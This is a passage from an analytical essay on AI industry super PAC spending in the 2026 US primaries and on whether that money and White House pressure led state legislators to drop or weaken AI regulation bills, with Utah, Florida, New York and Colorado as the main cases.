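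Bores also got more outside help than outside opposition, which should make the threat look less frightening. But his race accounted for 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries, so a legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill can't count on Public First spending $13 million to protect them.

### What the rest of the money achieved

The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, by Sledge's count. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan.

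Most candidates backed by AI super PACs won their primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates. Of these, 25 had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Many of these candidates would probably have won without the super PACs' help. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, and about 98 percent of House members who seek another term win renomination.

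Much of this spending rewarded incumbents rather than threatening them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May, Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, three sitting House Democrats who had all said AI needs regulation. Public First's side spent $880,000 to protect Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, from a primary challenger, Deseret News reported. An incumbent who gets such help may be grateful, and may also realize that the same group could back a rival next time.

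Some of Leading the Future's ads in Texas didn't mention AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Fairshake also ran ads that didn't mention crypto. The tactic makes sense when voters care more about other issues, and in one survey Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. A sponsor can therefore punish a legislator's vote on AI with attack ads about taxes or immigration, and voters may give the legislator little credit for that vote.

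But voters had strong opinions about AI when the subject came up. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted the government to regulate it more, according to Riccardi. The industry's money became something to campaign against. In October, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, announced $1.2 million in spending against candidates backed by Leading the Future, as Curi reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026).

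Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, although Republicans were losing that year for many other reasons.

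The network finished the cycle with just over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Threats of more campaign spending are less credible when the people who would fund it have started to regret what was already spent.

### Bills that stopped moving

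State legislators should be easier to frighten than members of Congress because their campaigns are so cheap. The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would pay for 160 state house campaigns at $50,000 each. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that in September 2025 three new super PACs, two of them funded by Meta, were preparing to spend up to $100 million or more, a significant portion of it on state races and policy fights. The Hill reported that Leading the Future later endorsed Republican state candidates, including the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses and Utah state senator Dan McCay.

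The clearest case of a bill dying under pressure is Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. After a House committee approved it unanimously, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". Days later, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Some later reports say it died in the Senate, but Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) also described it as stuck on the House floor.

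The memo almost certainly helped to stop the bill, but it didn't mention primaries. Utah's Republicans had recently seen Trump threaten Indiana's senators, and some may have imagined him doing the same to them. They may also have worried about lawsuits or losing broadband money, or agreed with the White House. McCay told Riccardi that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

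Florida Governor Ron DeSantis supported an AI bill that included parental controls for children's use of chatbots. The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Leading the Future's endorsement of Perez is consistent with his refusal, but it doesn't show that he refused in order to get the endorsement or avoid a challenger.

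Each bill in the table met opposition from a single powerful person. In the Colorado case, pressure from the governor led legislators in 2026 to scale back an earlier law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Fortune (2026).

| State | Measure | What happened | Key figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286, on large developers | Unanimous committee approval, but no final vote | House majority leader |
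| Florida | DeSantis's AI bill | Passed the Senate, but got no House vote | House speaker |
| New York | RAISE Act | Became law in a weaker form | Governor |
| Colorado | 2024 law on AI discrimination | Legislators scaled it back | Governor |

Carson calls these positions "choke points", and told Bloomberg Government that the people who occupy them "get cowed and intimidated". He heads Public First's nonprofit, so he is hardly neutral. But a sponsor who wants to stop a bill would spend much less to frighten one speaker than to frighten 40 ordinary members. Targeting the speaker also leaves less evidence, because when a leader sets a bill aside, nobody else has to cast a vote that a future challenger could bring up.

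The evidence of fear in these cases comes mostly from people on the losing side. Democratic legislators blamed industry pressure for Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act. Fox News reported that Bores said the industry's campaign against him was also aimed at Hochul, because "they want the governor to be intimidated". He may be right about the industry's intentions, but he can't know why Hochul acted. The changes brought the law closer to California's, which is a reasonable aim in itself.

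Ordinary lobbying could also explain a lot. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, told Riccardi that 166 of her state's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. In California, late amendments to the state's safety bill slashed fines and removed outside audits after technology lobbyists complained, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators can side with lobbyists because they find the arguments convincing or don't want companies to leave the state, without thinking about their next primary.

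### A supporter of AI rules unseats an incumbent

Fiefia also ran for the state Senate in 2026, in the clearest primary contest over AI in a Republican state. The incumbent, McCay, thought it was good that HB 286 had died, shared the White House's position and had Leading the Future's endorsement. Fiefia, the challenger, wanted regulation and criticised AI super PACs during the campaign, and won the Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

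AI was only part of the reason. Fiefia told the Salt Lake Tribune that the issues he heard about most were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. McCay blamed the cost of living and a bill he had sponsored to subsidise professional hockey in Salt Lake City. A veteran lobbyist thought McCay had lost conservative support by trying to change the state flag, according to the Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026).

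On the same day, voters ousted Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, after he helped approve a huge data center. The consultant who ran canvassing for his opponent said that once the approval became news, voters most often asked whether Adams was corrupt. So the contest that probably frightened other politicians most was about land, water and electricity, and only indirectly about the safety of AI models.

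Fiefia now plans to reintroduce his bill, according to PYMNTS. Utah's legislature will have at least one more senator who wants to regulate AI developers, which is a selection effect in favour of oversight. Congress could still make the bill pointless by passing the FRONTIER Act with a ban on such state rules.

### Did states pass fewer AI laws?

If threats had frightened many legislators, states should have passed fewer or weaker AI laws in 2026. They did pass slightly fewer. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29.

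Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, which may simply explain up to four of those ten missing states. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. Republicans don't seem to have held back much more than Democrats. About 61 percent of the states where Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of the states where Democrats held all three. If fear of Trump were the main reason for the decline, the gap should be wider.

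The content of the laws gives more reason to suspect an effect. Trump's executive order exempted child safety and data centers from its campaign against state laws, and states passed many laws on both. Fourteen states enacted rules for companion chatbots, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. In Utah, a narrower bill on companion chatbots cleared the House while HB 286 was stuck there. Legislators may have moved to subjects the White House would tolerate, though Babwah Brennen thinks child safety and data centers would have attracted attention anyway.

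Rules for the largest developers followed party lines much more closely. Democrats control California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed broad safety laws for these developers. Trump's endorsement can't help a challenger in a Democratic primary. The industry could still threaten Democratic legislators, but Illinois passed its law with a stricter audit requirement than the other two states. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law despite having opposed similar efforts, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

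Before the 2026 sessions, state lawmakers told Pluribus News that opposition to AI rules had emboldened them. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to complain about officials pressing Utah and other states to drop their AI bills. These statements come from the legislators most committed to AI rules, and those who quietly gave up had no reason to speak up. Even so, a Republican who signs a public complaint to Trump takes a real risk, and signing with 49 others makes it harder for Trump to retaliate.

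In late 2025, the threat of lawsuits and well-funded challengers had seemed capable of freezing state action, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Politico report. By the following September, legislators had come to see Trump's order as ineffective, after the Justice Department failed to bring the lawsuits he had threatened in it. In the reputation model described earlier, a sponsor who leaves one refusal unpunished loses the power to frighten everyone who comes later. Trump kept that power in Indiana by carrying out his threat, but he and the industry did much less to punish the legislators who defied them on AI.

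### When the party and the industry want different things

The White House and Leading the Future push Republican legislators in the same direction, because both want a national standard that overrides state laws. Together they may win a vote that neither could win alone. In the earlier worked example, a legislator valued the seat at 100 and lost 6 by conforming. Suppose the president and the industry could each add 0.04 to the risk of defeat. Either threat alone carries an expected loss of 4, which is less than the 6 lost by conforming, so the legislator ignores it, but both together carry an expected loss of 8, so the legislator gives in.

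Money from the other side can reverse that. If Guardrails Alliance or a similar group could also raise a legislator's risk of defeat by 0.04 for voting the president's way, the legislator would lose 6 + 4 = 10 by conforming, and would defy both the president and the industry. Public First's nonprofit has already launched a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. If it succeeds, a Republican who breaks with Trump on AI will have less to fear from primary voters.

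Democrats don't face the same double pressure. Many of them oppose preemption without strong federal rules, so an industry threat would usually push them away from their party. Accepting the industry's help can also be risky. In Los Angeles, Leading the Future supported Representative Jimmy Gomez in November against Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. California's top-two system made it possible for them to meet in the general election, and Guardrails Alliance targeted Gomez. A Democrat in a safe seat may therefore have as much to fear from activists who dislike AI companies as from the companies' money.

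The balance would be different in a vote on the government's own use of AI. Both industry networks focus on rules for AI companies, so neither has an obvious reason to defend a Republican who wants to investigate how the administration uses AI for surveillance or deportations. That member would have to face the president's threat without $13 million in support.
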